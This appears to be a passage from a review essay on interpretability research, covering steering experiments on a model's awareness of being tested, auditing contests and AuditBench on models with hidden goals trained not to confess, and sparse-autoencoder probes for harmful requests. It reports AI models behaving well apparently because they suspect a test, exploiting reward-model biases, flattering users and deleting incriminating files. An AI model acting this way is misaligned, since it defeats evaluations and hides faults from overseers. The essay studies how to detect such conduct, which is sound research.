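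Another reader defended Gao by arguing that pragmatic methods have limits. If developers find a warning sign inside a model and train the model until the sign disappears, the training may hide the sign and leave the fault in place. Using the sign to choose among models has a similar effect, but more slowly. Someone who understood the cause of the fault might be able to correct it directly. This is a good reason to want full understanding, but it doesn't show whether people can reach it in time.

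### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The pragmatists' favourite example comes from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model in 2025. Anthropic gave Claude 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Claude did nothing wrong in any of them, but in more than 80% of its responses it remarked that the scenario looked like a test, so its good behaviour might have depended on that suspicion.

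To find out, the researchers chose 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder. The other four came from pairs of prompts. For example, they recorded the activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those for "The following is a real scenario". They then steered the model away from each direction and repeated the tests:

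| Test | Responses that mentioned a test, before steering | Misaligned actions before steering | Misaligned actions after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | More than 80% | 0% | 0% to about 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 opportunities to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Opportunities for financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Steering along ten random autoencoder features produced no misaligned actions in the first test, so the increase wasn't just an effect of disturbing the network. Even the highest rate was below that of the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios.

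Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says that subtracting the activations for one pair of prompts worked here and that ambitious reverse-engineering was useless. Anthropic's system card presents the complicated tools more favourably. The company used a sparse autoencoder to discover that features related to fake content had become more active during training. In longer conversations, at least two directions, one of them an autoencoder feature, increased several kinds of bad behaviour. The simple method did at least as well as a great deal of expensive research, but that research helped to identify the problem.

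Anthropic acknowledges that it did all this without understanding the mechanism. The results cast doubt on the score of 0%, but they don't establish how often the model would misbehave in real use. The 8–9% is the highest result from 14 directions, and the researchers had adjusted the steering strength to produce visible effects without making the text incoherent. Steering may also have weakened the model's reasoning. In one case, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which was unusual for misbehaviour in these scenarios.

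A more worrying possibility is that the directions represented ethical behaviour as well as awareness of being tested. Steering would then have caused some of the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, because the pairs of prompts don't mention good or bad conduct, but can't rule it out. So researchers can intervene on a model usefully without understanding it, but they may need some understanding to interpret the results.

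The problem has since grown. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour were still modest.

### The auditing game

In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, ran a contest that Google DeepMind gives as its example of a proxy task that tests understanding itself. They wrote documents describing made-up biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One made-up bias was that reward models give recipes higher scores for including chocolate. They trained a model on these documents and then trained it to exploit some of the biases. The model also exploited biases it had encountered only in the documents, which suggested that it had acquired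 a general aim of pleasing reward models. They also trained it not to admit to such an aim.

Four teams who didn't know about the aim then investigated the model. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data all found the aim, using methods including sparse autoencoders, questioning the model and searching the data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and didn't find the aim.

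This result seems to favour looking inside the model, but the fourth team had neither the training data nor the weights. Marks later acknowledged that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, was a good alternative to the autoencoder. Google DeepMind notes that the data contained some obviously suspicious documents, so parts of the winning work amounted to an elaborate search. It doubts that this would work against a real hidden aim.

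Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the comparison more systematic in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

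| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus steering meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus many varied prompts that supply the opening words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus many varied pieces of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

A second AI model wrote the prompts for the methods in the last two rows, and without its help these methods did no better than conversation. Five tools that used the tested models' internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups, whose models had learned their behaviour from documents and had been trained less strongly against confessing it. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations.

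Part of the trouble came from the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes neglected a tool, couldn't separate useful output from noise, or failed to turn good evidence into a hypothesis. Haiku is a small model, and an agent built on a stronger one might get more from the same tools.

The success of the simpler methods may not last either. Their advantage came mostly from models trained on documents, and it largely disappeared for models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a related pattern in a different set of test models, where an auditor without access to a model's internals found its planted bias more often when the model put that bias into words more readily (a correlation of 0.79). A reader of Google DeepMind's post argued that supplying the opening words of a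 reply works on current models partly because they don't check for it, and that smarter models probably will.

These findings weaken the evidence that simple methods work against a model that is good at hiding its aims, the case that worries Gao. They don't show that tools for reading activations would do better.

### Why Google DeepMind cut back sparse autoencoder research

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At first it mostly tried to reconstruct activations more accurately from a small number of features, and by its own account learned little about whether the features were useful. It then looked for a task that good features should help with.

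Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful requests to a chatbot and tested them on unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) data. They expected a probe that used only a few readable features to ignore accidental patterns in the training data, and so to generalise better than an ordinary linear probe, which can use the whole activation.

The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from different collections than the 4,046 training prompts. They included new jailbreaks, which are phrasings meant to get around a model's refusals, and requests that only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters without answering it.

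The ordinary probe had a perfect AUC on the training prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features could, and it also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

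They also trained ordinary probes on activations that the autoencoder had rebuilt. These probes scored about 0.001 lower than probes on the original activations on the training prompts, and 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had evidently discarded information that mattered most on unfamiliar prompts.

Inspecting the features did help the researchers notice that the harmless training prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting question marks. They removed such differences, which probably helped the ordinary probe too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could also reveal misleading patterns like this.

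Marks disagreed with the conclusion about autoencoders, arguing that even a perfect one, with a clear feature for every concept in the model, might not produce probes that generalise better. In Marks's view, the experiment tested whether classifiers do better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, so the result was as much evidence against interpretability in general as against autoencoders. Smith and colleagues partly accepted this, saying they had become less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should lead to better probes.

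Nanda replied that the decision didn't depend on this experiment alone. Autoencoders had also given disappointing results on other tasks, such as making models forget information, and most of their successes seemed contrived or involved discovering things nobody had thought to look for. The team therefore kept using them for discovery but stopped prioritizing work to improve them. This seems reasonable, since the field had put so much effort into autoencoders that they should have had more clear successes by then.

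A later result supports the team's complaint about its old measure of progress. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from features they had chosen. Three of the four leading designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well and still miss most of what they contain. The experiment compared each autoencoder's output with known features rather than testing its use in a practical task, which is closer to the kind of test Gao wants.

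### Marks's rule

Marks's rule of thumb for predicting such disappointments is that interpretability probably won't beat the best ordinary training on problems that people can easily bring out and recognise in a model's behaviour. Given examples and a reliable way to score the answers, ordinary training is very good at producing the desired behaviour, even if no one understands how the network does it.

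The sycophancy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely flattering in 2025, fits the rule. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, notes that people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and that OpenAI fixed it with better training and a better system prompt. As far as the public knows, neither step involved analysing circuits or activations. Orgad and colleagues likewise cite a benchmark in which prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did.

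The rule leaves interpretability with problems where people can't give ordinary training what it needs. Sometimes they can't judge the behaviour even when they see it. For example, a model might write code that cheats too subtly for reviewers to catch, although its activations contain the information that it is cheating. In other cases, including deceptive alignment, people can't get examples on which a good model and a bad one would act differently.

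Marks and colleagues tried the second kind of problem in 2024, with a classifier that sorted biographies into professors and nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier learned to detect gender. The researchers found and removed the features related to gender, and the classifier then sorted by profession, without having seen any biographies of female professors or male nurses. Deleting gendered words from the biographies was later found to work well too. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than it looked, but still thinks interpretability can solve problems like this when no such shortcut exists.

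The Sonnet 4.5 case also fits the rule. The obvious remedy was to write more realistic tests, but this is hard when the model can recognise text written by other AI models. Steering gave the researchers another option. Such cases may become more common. Potts would rely on behavioural testing for now, but expects it to start failing as the stakes rise and models face more adversarial situations. Potts would therefore invest in interpretability before that happens.

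### When the proxy replaces the understanding

Any measure can stop being useful when people try too hard to improve their scores on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark and still miss every lie that a careful model tells. The team advises researchers to keep asking how their proxy could stop tracking their ultimate goal, and to replace it when it does.

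A proxy can also distort research when nobody is gaming it. Methods that use a model's internals take more work than prompting, and if only the score counts, researchers will drop them whenever prompting works equally well. They may then miss a discovery about how the network works because it didn't immediately improve the score. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the steering work on Sonnet 4.5, prefers to explore freely and use objective tasks mainly as a check at the end. In the steering work, choosing whichever vector produced the most misbehaviour would have guaranteed an alarming result.

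According to Google DeepMind, a proxy task can be a prediction that follows from an explanation and might turn out to be false, not just a benchmark. For example, researchers studying models that reason step by step suspected that the original model, before this training, could already go back and reconsider, and that training had taught it when to do so. If so, the original model should improve when something else triggers the reconsidering. They built a hybrid in which the original model wrote the text and the trained model was used only to choose when to steer it into reconsidering. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance.

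This answer brings the two programmes much closer together. Gao's team passed a proxy task in this sense when it correctly predicted that long lists would cause errors in its bracket circuit, although there was no practical need for a better way to close brackets. Under this requirement, ambitious research also doesn't have to beat prompting at everything.

But a correct prediction supports an explanation only if rival explanations predict something else. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, the explanation that the model behaves better when it suspects a test predicted that steering would increase misbehaviour, but so did the explanation that these directions contain some of the model's ethics. The financial crime scenarios partly separate the two. The model rarely mentioned a test there, so removing its suspicion should have had little effect, whereas removing some of its ethics could still have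 increased misbehaviour. Its rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero, which favours the first explanation, unless those scenarios weren't tempting enough for either change to matter.
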